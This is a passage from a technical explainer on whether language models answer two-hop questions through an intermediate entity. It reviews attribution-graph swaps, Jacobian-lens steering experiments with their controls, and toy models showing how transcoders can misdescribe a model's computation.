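In the swaps that needed a stronger injection, the new place wasn't a US state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for such places may "fit" less naturally into the mechanisms active on the original prompt. This makes sense if those mechanisms are partly specialised for states. For example, the "say a capital" features on this prompt might promote "Sacramento" more than "Beijing". But the inserted groups may also have differed in how many features they contained or how strongly those features connect to the answer, and either difference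 would change the strength needed. Inserting the China features into a prompt about a country would help separate these explanations. If they still need the same extra strength there, the mismatch with US states is not the reason.

### How much the researcher can choose

The experiment involved deciding what to call each feature, which features to group, how strongly to change them and in which layers. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they couldn't move a feature between groups to improve a result. That safeguard doesn't cover strengths and layers. Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of strength as "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven", and keeping the layer range with the largest effect means choosing it by its result.

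If a researcher tries five strengths and ten ranges, at least one of the 50 combinations will very likely change the answer. But trying 50 settings is much less likely to produce one particular word, "Sacramento", from a vocabulary of many thousands. The freedom to choose settings is therefore more likely to exaggerate the size of an effect than to produce a correct swap by chance. It's a bigger problem for inhibition, where any fall in the probability of "Austin" can look like success.

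Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the cases they published as a biased sample of successes. The Dallas result therefore shows that Haiku can use an intermediate step, but gives little evidence of how often it does.

### The same prompt in open models

Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers have repeated the experiment on smaller open models. Hanna and colleagues used Gemma 2 (2B) with a cross-layer transcoder of 2.5 million features. They found Texas features in the graph for Dallas and California features in the graph for Oakland. They then multiplied the Texas activations at the "Dallas" position by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value, using constrained patching in layers 16 to 21.

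They give the model's five most likely next tokens for the wording "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in":

| Before the swap | Probability | After the swap | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | Sacramento | 0.303 |
| not | 0.077 | San | 0.112 |
| the | 0.053 | Austin | 0.087 |
| Texas | 0.041 | not | 0.077 |
| Fort | 0.036 | the | 0.041 |

In this wording, "Dallas" comes before "capital", so a swap at "Dallas" changes the state before the model has read that the question asks for its capital. This makes it less likely that the Texas features were an early form of the answer.

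The token "San" wasn't in the top five before the swap, so its probability must have at least tripled. It could be the start of "San Francisco" or "San Diego", which are in California but aren't its capital. (It could also be the start of "San Antonio", but inhibiting Texas should make that less likely.) We would expect this increase if the California features add to the scores of Californian places in general. But "Sacramento" was still 2.7 times as likely as "San", so the request for a capital also affected the output. Both addition and lookup could produce this pattern.

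The experiment changed the features' contributions far more than a normal change of prompt would. Changing Dallas to Oakland in the prompt would remove the Texas features' contribution once and add the California features' contribution once. The experiment subtracted the Texas contribution five times over and added the California contribution at ten times its original strength. The result shows that these features can control the answer, but not how much of the answer normally depends on them.

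In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (2025), Lin describes steering the Dallas graph in Gemma through Neuronpedia's web interface. Inhibiting the "capital" group made the model answer "Texas". Inhibiting the Texas group made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York, and adding a California feature produced "Sacramento". In *ADAG* (2026), steering a group of raw neurons in Llama 3.1 8B also produced "Texas".

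The answer "Albany" suggests that any direct link from Dallas to Austin in Gemma is too weak to keep "Austin" as the top prediction without the Texas features. However, setting those features below zero might also suppress "Austin" directly, so the direct link may be stronger than this result suggests. Lin calls the results pretty strong evidence for the circuit but not proof.

### Swaps with random controls

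Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested what happens when a researcher uses the same freedom with the wrong features, which none of these demonstrations shows. They used Gemma 2 (2B) and started with the human-labelled Dallas graph on Neuronpedia, which groups 21 features into five supernodes. For each of the other 49 states, they took a prompt about a city there, suppressed that state's features and inserted features from the Dallas graph to try to make the model answer "Austin".

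Swapping features chosen by their labels worked for 38 of the 49 states. Swapping the same number of random features from the same layers worked for none. Choosing the most influential features in the graph, regardless of their meaning, worked for at most six states, even with about 100 features per swap. The labels therefore carry information beyond the features' influence.

Birardi and Paulo then used automatically generated groups to try all 2,450 ordered pairs of different states. They redirected the answer to the intended capital in 72.8% of pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features. They searched for the best strength for the random sets in a similar way, which is good evidence that tuning alone doesn't explain the successes. They also let the attention patterns change, so the successes don't depend on frozen attention.

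The 72.8% is the share of pairs for which at least one of several interventions worked. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried changing the features for the city, the state, the capital, and every combination of these. The best combination varied, mostly with the state they were trying to insert. Changing the features for the capital changes the answer itself, which would work even if Gemma had memorised it, so the 72.8% is not the share of questions that Gemma answers by way of the state. Only the pairs where changing the state features alone was enough are evidence about whether the state is an intermediate step.

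Their failures are also partly due to gaps in Gemma's knowledge. Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska rarely worked as targets, and Birardi and Paulo point out that Gemma often doesn't give those states' capitals even without intervention. Screening the questions beforehand would have removed many of these cases.

In a different test, Patel and colleagues checked only whether the bridge appears and affects the answer. They built graphs of Gemma 2 (2B) answering 100 two-hop questions about capitals, half with a US state as the bridge and half with a country. Their automated labelling found a supernode for the bridge in 97 of the graphs and missed bridge features that were present in two of the other three. Setting the bridge supernodes to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it, including on questions the model had originally answered wrongly.

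These interventions were much weaker than Hanna and colleagues' and still had an effect, so the bridge's influence isn't limited to extreme intervention strengths. But a change in probability is easier to produce than a change of answer, and the interventions don't show how much of the answer came from elsewhere.

In a 2025 review of this research, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from several laboratories found that replications in open models reproduced many of the original findings, but with some uninterpretable components and missing pieces. Birardi and Paulo measured one such gap in the human-labelled Dallas graph, whose 21 grouped features carry only 30% of the influence from the prompt to the answer.

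### Scoring the case

The table compares the evidence with the six criteria for a faithful step:

| Criterion | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 2 (2B) |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents Texas | Met | Met |
| Removing Texas harms the answer | Met, with negative steering | Met |
| Replacing Texas gives the predicted answer | Met in all five swaps | Met, with strong steering |
| Texas acts before the answer | Partly met | Partly met |
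| The intervention changes only what it should | Partly met | Partly met |
| Size of the mediated share | Unknown | Unknown |

The evidence on timing comes mainly from the order of features in the graph and, for Gemma, from a successful swap at "Dallas". Repeating the swap from Texas to California while gradually extending the patched range would test the timing more directly. If the effect disappeared once the range covered the layers with "say Austin" and "say Sacramento" features, the effect must have been passing through the MLPs in those layers. That would support a lookup over simple addition.

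Inhibiting "Dallas" left "say a capital" mostly intact, and random features almost never redirected Gemma's answer, which suggests that the interventions were precise. Two of the controls suggested earlier are still missing: inserting Texas features from a Houston prompt, and trying the California swap on other questions about the state, such as its largest city or governor.

To estimate the mediated share, researchers would need to do the swap at natural strength, setting the Texas features to zero and the California features to their values on the Oakland prompt. The estimate would probably be too low because the features capture only part of the mechanism, but it would be easier to interpret than one from a swap at −4 and 10.

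By the permissive standard, Texas was a faithful step in Haiku's answer. The swaps make it plausible that Texas also meets the strict standard, but as long as they rely on steering beyond natural strength, they can't rule out that the shortcut alone would have produced "Austin".

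## Ruling out other explanations of a successful swap

Replacing Texas with California made Haiku answer "Sacramento", but this could happen without the model looking up a capital. The inserted California features might already partly encode "Sacramento", so the researcher would have inserted the answer along with the state. Or "California" and "Sacramento" might share a general Californian direction, which the model adds to a preference for capitals, as the parallel-constraints account describes.

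*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) reports experiments that test both possibilities. The experiments use directions from the Jacobian lens (J-lens) instead of transcoder features.

### The Jacobian lens

The J-lens refines the logit lens, which works only if a direction means the same thing in every layer. That is roughly true near the end of a model, but in earlier layers the logit lens often produces meaningless fragments. The J-lens first translates an early activation into the final layer's terms.

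Suppose a researcher nudges the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. The nudge travels through the remaining layers and shifts the final residual stream at that position and at later ones. For very small nudges, the shift is proportional to the nudge, and the matrix that converts one into the other is called the Jacobian. It differs from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over token positions and a thousand short passages of ordinary text:

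J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all passages and all positions t′ ≥ t.

To read an activation h, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual normalisation and its unembedding matrix W_U:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ) h)).

The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each token also has a direction at each layer, given by the matching row of W_U J(ℓ). Adding the direction for "spider", v_spider, to the layer's activations makes the model more likely on average to output "spider", either immediately or later in the text.

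The averaging matters for two-hop questions because, in a prompt about a spider's legs, the activations that represent the spider also make the model more likely to say "eight". That connection rarely comes up in a thousand unrelated passages, so the averaged direction should reflect the word "spider" more than its use in one question, though it may still partly represent "eight".

*J-Space* (2026) compares the two lenses on the 34-layer Gemma 3 (4B), using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first in layers 22 to 24, followed by body parts such as "legs" and "claws" at layer 25. The logit lens didn't show "spider" until after layer 26.

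### Swapping spider for ant

The best-known example in the Anthropic paper is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes with "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranks highly in the J-lens readings in the middle layers. To replace it with "ant", Gurnee and colleagues use the paper's coordinate swap, which in symbols is:

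V = [v_spider, v_ant]

c = V⁺h

new h = h + V(σ(c) − c).

Here V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. It gives the two coordinates in c that best describe h as a mixture of the two directions, allowing for any overlap between them. The function σ swaps the coordinates. If they are 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant" (invented numbers), they become 1 and 5, which subtracts 4 · v_spider from the activation and adds 4 · v_ant.

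After the swap, Sonnet 4.5 answered "6", the number of legs on an ant.

A coordinate swap is gentler than the swap in Gemma 2, which multiplied the Texas features by −4 and the California features by 10. It gives "ant" the strength that "spider" had in that activation, and vice versa. If this changes the answer, the model's own representation of the bridge was probably strong enough to decide the answer, as the strict standard requires. However, the researchers swap the coordinates at every token position and in many layers, so the total change can still be large.

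They then tried 50 two-hop prompts with known bridges, replacing each bridge with a random one from the same category. They counted a swap as a success only if the answer matching the replacement became the model's top prediction.

| Model | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% |

The gap between Haiku and the larger models is only eight prompts, which could be due to chance in a set of this size. The researchers also say they confirmed that the bridge appeared in the J-lens readings before swapping it, so the rates may be higher than for two-hop questions in general.

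### Swapping the answer for comparison

The swaps could still have worked by inserting part of the answer. Suppose the direction for each animal contains a little of its number of legs:

v_spider = s + 0.2 · v_8

v_ant = a + 0.2 · v_6

where s and a are the parts that represent only the animals. In the example above, subtracting 4 · v_spider and adding 4 · v_ant would then also remove 0.8 units of "8" and insert 0.8 units of "6".

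If that hidden change was responsible, swapping "8" for "6" directly in the same layer should work just as well. Before the swap, the activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", so it also contains 1 unit of "8" and 0.2 units of "6". Exchanging these amounts removes 0.8 units of "8" and adds 0.8 units of "6", the same changes the animal swap made. If the model has already begun to compute the answer, the direct swap should have a larger effect.

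Gurnee and colleagues made this comparison on Sonnet 4.5 by applying both kinds of swap at different depths in the trials where the swap had succeeded. The bridge swap took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier than the answer swap. (They number layers from 0 to 100 whatever the model's size, so this is presumably 17 percent of the model's depth.) So in some layers, replacing the bridge changes the answer but replacing the answer itself does little. A hidden "6" can't explain the change in those layers, because inserting a "6" there has little effect.

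They also deleted the ten most active J-lens directions at each token position, sparing those for the model's ten most likely output tokens to avoid deleting the answer itself. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-hop prompts fell from nearly perfect to near zero, while most next-word predictions on ordinary text changed far less. This is consistent with the model needing its intermediate steps, but deleting ten directions across many layers is a blunt intervention, so it is weaker evidence about any particular bridge than a swap.

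### The "Frenchness" alternative

Anthropic also asked Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, to review the paper. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he regards a version of the parallel-constraints account as the main alternative to real two-step recall. His example is "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model may have a general direction for Frenchness, so that

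France = Frenchness + country

Paris = Frenchness + capital city.

The model could work out in parallel that champagne is French and that the question asks for a capital, and add the two to get "Paris". Swapping France for China would then change the sum to "Beijing", so the swap would succeed even though the model never looked up the capital of France.

Comparing the swaps by depth also tests this account. Swapping France for China and swapping Paris for Beijing both subtract Frenchness and add Chineseness, because the shared "country" or "capital city" part cancels out. If the account were right, the two swaps should be about equally effective in any given layer. Nanda points out that the bridge swap was significantly more effective in the middle layers, so he considers the Frenchness account unlikely.

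His team also reproduced the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. On some of the Qwen prompts he looked at, swapping the bridge and swapping the answer were about equally effective, so those prompts don't distinguish between the two explanations. The Anthropic result is a median, so it could also include some prompts with no gap. That result counts against parallel constraints as a general explanation, but a researcher who wants to know how a model answers a particular question needs to make the comparison on that question.

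The depth test also doesn't rule out a looser version of the parallel account. Perhaps one group of layers identifies France and a later group then raises the scores of everything French, while the wording of the question raises the scores of all capitals. Swapping France would then work at earlier layers than swapping Paris, because the model would not yet have computed any score for "Paris" at those layers. France would still be a faithful step, since the model uses it to reach "Paris", but the second hop would be a broad association instead of a lookup of one fact.

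Numerical answers are harder to explain by association. "Beijing" is closely associated with China whatever the question, but "6" is only weakly associated with ants unless the question is about legs.

Arithmetic gives the clearest evidence that the model's computation depends on the step. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, where the intermediate results are 21 and 42 and the answer is 49. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model favour 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. If the swaps worked through general associations with 63, the model should have favoured the same numbers both times.

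They also tested the timing of these steps on Opus 4.5 without using the J-lens. They averaged the activations over prompts for each of two values of an intermediate result, then added the difference between the averages at a single layer. Changing the 21 altered the answer when they did it around layer 71 of 100, but had no effect much earlier or later. Changing the 42 altered the answer around layer 79, and changing the 49 did so only in the last few layers. Serial composition predicts this pattern. But a model may handle arithmetic differently from geography, so the result supports serial composition for two-hop recall only indirectly.

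Nanda distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms, and he places the J-lens firmly in the first group. A swap can show that the answer depends on a variable with the value "France", but not which attention heads or MLP layers turned that value into "Paris", although researchers may be able to infer some of this from the effects of further swaps. Attribution graphs are meant to supply the missing information.

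### Finding the bridge without the lens

A swap might also change the answer because J-lens directions are chosen for their effect on the model's output, even if the model normally stores its bridge entities somewhere else. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues built a second representation of each bridge without using the lens. They collected prompts that implied the same bridge through different clues and asked different questions about it. For China, one prompt might mention the Great Wall and ask about the currency, while another mentions Mao and asks about the language. They averaged the activations over these prompts and subtracted the average for all bridges. They call the result a probe. Because the questions differ, it should contain less of any one answer than an average over prompts that all ask for the capital.

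They then split each probe in two. The first part was the best approximation they could find using 25 J-lens directions. They call this the J-space component, and it typically accounted for only 10–15% of the probe's variance. The second part was everything left over. They repeated the swap with each part on 90 two-hop prompts:

| What they swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
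| The J-space component of the probe | 61% |
| The remainder of the probe | 28% |
| The remainder, with the bridge's J-lens coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

Changing the remainder redirected less than half as many answers as changing the J-space component, although the remainder contained most of the variance. Even this effect came mostly through the J-space, because changing the remainder evidently led later layers to write the new bridge into the J-lens directions. When the researchers prevented this, nearly all of the effect disappeared.

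The test makes it unlikely that the real bridge is in a part of the activations the lens doesn't capture, at least on the prompts where the swaps worked. It is less useful for ruling out that the swap inserts the answer along with the bridge. J-lens readings for a concept tend to include related words, so the 25 directions for China might include "Beijing". Swapping that component would then insert part of the answer, and holding its coordinates fixed would block the same part. The comparison by depth is still the best evidence on whether the swap inserts the answer.

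### What a failed swap means

The swaps failed on 30% of the 50 prompts in the two larger models and on 46% in Haiku 4.5. These failures aren't necessarily shortcuts, because another experiment in the same paper shows that the method often misses entities the model must be using. Gurnee and colleagues made 192 swaps on one-hop prompts that name the entity, such as "the capital of France is". A model can't answer such a question reliably without using the entity, so in principle nearly every swap should have worked. Only 76 did, or 101 when they doubled the strength.

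The success rate depended heavily on the kind of entity. At normal strength, swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 cases. Swaps between months worked some of the time, swaps between animals rarely worked, and swaps between number words never did. A failed swap is therefore better evidence of a shortcut when the bridge is a country than when it is a number. A researcher would learn very little from a failed swap on a question that goes from Haydn's age at death to iridium, because the bridge is a number.

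Most failures occurred where the original entity was only weakly present in the J-lens readings. The model typically kept its original answer, but the new answer often appeared lower in the ranking. Many of these swaps therefore seem to have moved the model toward the new answer, but not far enough to change its output. Swaps of number words may instead have failed because the model stores small numbers in a form that doesn't match the directions for the words.

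Swaps can also fail when a name consists of several tokens, because the J-lens has only one direction per token. When a prompt identifies Tchaikovsky only by two of his ballets and asks for his nationality, the model answers "Russian", and swapping the directions for "tch" and "beeth" (the first tokens of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven") doesn't change the answer. The researchers therefore built directions for whole names by averaging the model's activations just before it would say each name. Swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven with these directions changed the answer to "German". This problem can't explain the failures on the original 50 prompts, because all their bridges are single tokens.

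Nanda also suggests that a model may not store a concept along a general direction if only one circuit uses it, because a general direction is useful when many parts of the model need to read the concept. A swap along the general direction would then miss the concept, and the model could work out the bridge, use it, and still give its original answer.

Some of the failures may well be shortcuts, but the success rate alone can't show how many. If the controls are sound, 70% is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how often the bridge mattered on those 50 prompts.

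### Tests on smaller models

The evidence from smaller open models is more mixed. *JLence*, an independent reproduction on Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models, tests a prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. In the 42-layer Gemma 2 (9B), the J-lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25, six layers before the logit lens did, with "France" close behind. In Qwen2.5 (1.5B), "France" ranked first at layer 6, and "Paris" was near the top from layer 7.

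The prompt is a poor test of parallel processing, even though the bridge and the answer appear almost together. The Eiffel Tower is itself in Paris, so a model could connect the two directly. The J-lens also includes effects on words that come later in the text. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that the lens's readings amount to an expectation over the model's future outputs. "Paris" may therefore rank highly alongside "France" because the model is about to output it, however it found the answer. The paper proposes a modified lens and reports that it is significantly better at reading out the correct intermediate concepts.

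A more serious problem is that a swap can change answers to questions it shouldn't affect. In *JLence*, replacing France with China changed the model's answers about France's capital, language, continent and currency to the Chinese ones, as in Claude. As a control, *JLence* applied the same swap to a question about the capital of Germany, where the answer should have stayed the same. It did in Qwen2.5 (7B), where the probability of "Beijing" was only about 0.005. But in Qwen2.5 (1.5B), the probability of "Berlin" fell from 0.48 to 0.008. In Gemma 2 (9B), "Berlin" had a probability of 0.58 before the swap, and "Beijing" had a probability of 0.72 after it.

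In that Gemma model, the "France" direction seems to contain a large component shared by European countries, so a successful swap from France to China would not show that the model had identified France in particular. The control takes little work and its result doesn't improve steadily with model size, so researchers should run it on every model they study.

The deletion result didn't replicate in small models either. In Gemma 2 (9B), removing a set of J-lens directions reduced performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, but removing the same number of random directions reduced it by 31.8%. The deletion procedure was cruder than Anthropic's and the model was much smaller, so either could explain why the result differed from Anthropic's.

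*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) concludes from tests on Minerva-7B that the J-lens is more useful for reading activations than for changing them. In the middle layers, the J-lens showed relevant content on four prompts where the logit lens showed none, and the reverse never happened. But when the researchers used the J-lens to erase a direction linked to a false answer, the response got worse in 3 of 25 cases. In the Claude models, by contrast, swaps along J-lens directions changed answers substantially more often than swaps along logit-lens directions.

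Nanda also expects the lens's errors to matter more for interventions than for reading. A J-lens direction only approximates the one the model uses, so removing it deletes only part of the concept. Researchers may compensate by steering more strongly, but this also amplifies whatever else the direction contains, including any trace of the answer.

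## Checking that the graph describes the model and not the tool

An attribution graph shows a route from the question to the answer, which a swap does not. But the graph's nodes are transcoder features, so the route may exist in the transcoder and not in the model. In Haiku's graph for the Dallas prompt, one edge connects "Dallas" directly to "say Austin", bypassing Texas. Haiku may have memorised that link, or the transcoder may have introduced it.

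### Matching the output by different means

A transcoder is trained to produce the same output as an MLP layer, but it may compute that output differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list through different steps. Olah thinks researchers underestimated this risk when they moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder with interpretable features and accurate reconstructions won't mislead researchers about what the activations contain, but a transcoder can reproduce a layer's output accurately and still misdescribe how the layer computes it.

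There is a limit to how wrong a graph built from per-layer transcoders can be, because the transcoders have to match the model's true activations at every layer, with only one nonlinear step each time. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same program.

But a good match still leaves room for error. The researchers behind *Sparse Transformer* trained a transcoder on a model whose true features they knew. Its reconstruction error was only 1%, but the vectors its features wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, where 1 would mean identical directions. (A sparse autoencoder did worse, at 0.465.)

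### Olah's toy model

Olah built a small example in which the transcoder is demonstrably wrong. The layer to be imitated takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i).

In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data finds almost exactly the right features, one for the positive part of each number and one for the negative part.

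Olah then made one particular input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), recur throughout the training data. With p making up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an additional feature that contributes

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b),

where λ and b are constants. This feature is active when the input closely resembles p, and it outputs p. The original layer has nothing like it and treats p the same as any other input. The transcoder's ordinary features for the first three numbers also shifted, so that they were no longer active on p.

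The sparsity penalty explains why, since handling p correctly takes three active features, one for each 1 in the list, while the memorising feature handles it alone. Using fewer active features is only worthwhile if p comes up often. Olah found that memorisation depended on the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty.

Both solutions give the right output for p, but they respond differently to changes. With λ = 1 and b = 2, chosen here for illustration, the memorising feature outputs x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 in each of the first three places, which is 1 for p. If x₁ drops to 0.5, the real layer returns (0.5, 1, 1), but the memorising feature returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Other features may switch on and make up some of the difference. But a graph for p would still show each output depending on all three inputs, although in the real layer each depends on only one.

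Real training text also contains repetition. If enough of a transcoder's training sentences mention Dallas and Austin together, it could learn a feature for the pair even if the model has no such association. The risk would be highest for the best-known facts, which researchers tend to use in demonstrations. However, Olah describes the results as very preliminary, and a layer that computes absolute values is much simpler than a language model.

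Olah also tried a remedy called Jacobian matching, which trains the transcoder to respond to small changes in its input as the real layer does. At p, the real layer's Jacobian is diagonal, because each output depends only on its own input, while the memorising transcoder's is not. Olah therefore added the difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss. Computing both in full would take a lot of computation for a large model, but it is enough to compare their effects on random vectors. In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the memorising feature and left the ordinary ones slightly distorted.

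Training a transcoder to match the original model's Jacobian may not work as well in practice. The transcoder could learn features that have large weights but are barely active, which would imitate the Jacobian without doing much of the computation. And if the original model stores features in superposition, its Jacobian will include small interference effects that the transcoder shouldn't copy.

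### Two hops rewritten as one

Cross-layer transcoders are less constrained than per-layer ones to match the model's layer-by-layer computation, because their early features can write directly to much later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that they can therefore represent a two-step computation as two separate one-step computations, which is the mistake that would matter most in a two-hop test.

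The researchers built a tiny network by hand, so they knew its true circuit. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true if the two inputs differ. The network has two MLP layers and no attention:

first layer: e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

second layer: i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

If a and b differ, exactly one of e and f is 1. If a and b are the same, e and f are both 0. The values g and h depend on c and d in the same way. The sum of e, f, g and h is 2 only if both pairs differ, and the answer, i, is 1 only in that case. The intermediate values e to h correspond to Texas, since the second layer computes the answer from them.

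The researchers then trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. Both reconstructed the network's activations perfectly, but they did so differently:

| | Source of the intermediate values | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | The inputs | The intermediate values |
| Per-layer transcoder | The inputs | The intermediate values |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The inputs | The inputs |

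With enough features and a strong enough sparsity penalty, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) activated no features in the second layer. It used eight features in the first layer as a lookup table. Four each activated on one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the answer. The other four activated on a pair that didn't differ and cancelled the corresponding values. In a graph built from this transcoder, the intermediate values would have no effect on later steps, and the answer would come directly from the inputs. But in the real network, cutting the connection between the two layers prevents it from producing the right answer.

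Training encourages the CLT to do this because the penalty depends mainly on how many features are active. Once a first-layer feature is active, having it write to another layer adds little to the penalty. The penalty also depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors, but it measures that length after joining them into one long vector. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a total length of √4 = 2, while four separate features would have lengths adding up to 4. The tanh function in the usual penalty then levels off, so additional length adds even less.

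One reader of the study pointed out that a single MLP layer could compute the whole expression, and asked whether it mattered that the CLT had found such a solution. The researchers replied that a CLT is supposed to show how this network solved the task, and this network used two steps. Another reader suggested testing values other than 1 and −1 to see whether the CLT's outputs differ from the network's and whether the per-layer transcoder does better. This reader considered an unfaithful circuit a problem only if it makes wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. The researchers consider faithfulness a stronger requirement than correct prediction, because two programs can use different methods and still multiply any pair of numbers correctly.

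For two-hop questions, this disagreement makes little practical difference. A swap creates a combination that ordinary text would rarely produce, in which the prompt mentions Dallas but the model represents California as the state Dallas is in. A graph that skips the bridge predicts that the swap will have no effect, so it also fails by the second reader's standard.

The most direct fix would be to penalize the sum of the decoder vectors' individual lengths, so that the penalty for writing to four layers is 4 instead of 2. The researchers hadn't tried this, but one commenter on the study had, while training CLTs for Qwen3 models. It barely changed how the active features were distributed over the layers and made the penalty harder to tune. Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, for example five. A CLT could still skip a step within that window, but not jump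 from the start of the model to the end.

### Signs of skipped steps in language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a large model, so the evidence from large models is indirect. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 under matched conditions. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, as we'd expect if early features were taking the place of later ones. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. Not every CLT shows this pattern. In the multi-laboratory review by Lindsey and colleagues, one group reports that the number of active features generally rose with depth and dropped sharply only in the last few layers.

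Graphs for several dozen prompts on Gemma 2 (2B) showed a similar contrast. With per-layer transcoders, every layer contributed about equally to the top prediction. With an open CLT, nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers. Some of this difference is harmless, because a CLT is designed to attribute information that the model repeats in, say, ten layers entirely to the first of them. The early layers will then dominate the total even if no step is missing.

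One example from Gemma is harder to explain that way. The MIT software licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma predicts "sell" with near certainty. In the per-layer graph, two groups of late features combine to produce this prediction. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other promotes present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 controls. Inhibiting them made Gemma write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

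The CLT graph had no counterpart to these verb features. Its "sell" features connected mostly to features in the first two layers, which suggested that Gemma had memorised the licence. A reader objected that the gap might come from a single missing feature and not a general bias. The researchers concede that Gemma could have memorised the licence, as the CLT graph suggests, and that the per-layer transcoders could be showing structure that Gemma doesn't use. The steering results count against that, since inhibiting the verb features changed Gemma's own output in the expected way.

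Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a related problem with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The per-layer graph contained a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features in layer 1. Collapsing the path makes the graph easier to read and makes it less likely that a single missing feature will stop researchers from tracing the chain further back. But in the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT graph showed none of this interaction. If the original model does the same as the per-layer graph, the CLT graph is unfaithful. For a capital-analogy prompt like this, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the per-layer one.

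Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) give preliminary evidence from cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 (2B) and Llama 3.2 (1B) in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron in the original model, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They suspect that the cross-layer connections don't reflect the original computation. However, a feature that correctly summarises what several layers compute might not resemble a single neuron either.

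A direct edge from subject to answer in a CLT graph is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a shortcut. The edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" could be a memorised link in Haiku, or part of the route through Texas that the transcoder has compressed into one step. In the second case, the graph would also make the answer look less dependent on Texas than it is in the model.

The same bias makes a bridge more convincing when it does appear in a CLT graph. The sparsity penalty pushed Haiku's transcoder toward skipping Texas, but Texas features still appeared between "Dallas" and "Austin", and replacing them changed Haiku's answer. The graph and the swaps are much stronger evidence for the route through Texas than for the shortcut.

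### Disturbing the model and its substitute

Ameisen and colleagues also tested their graphs more systematically. On 20 prompts, they deleted each feature in turn from the original model and measured how the activations of later features changed. They then compared these changes with the graph's estimates of how strongly each feature influences the others. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.72. Few pairs of features had a strong influence in the graph but no effect in the model, or the reverse.

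This is a good result, but the test was easier to pass than it looks. It ignored whether effects were positive or negative, and it compared rankings, which can be right even when the predicted sizes are far off. Some of the agreement was also nearly guaranteed, because with attention frozen, intervening on a transcoder feature nearly always confirms that feature's direct edges.

A stricter test compares how the original model and the local replacement model respond to the same disturbance. Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the activations at one token position in both models, for example by changing an earlier feature, and compared the resulting changes at each later layer. After one layer, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised error of about 0.4. Most of that error comes from a mismatch in the direction of the changes rather than their size, because even a perfectly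 scaled prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 has an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

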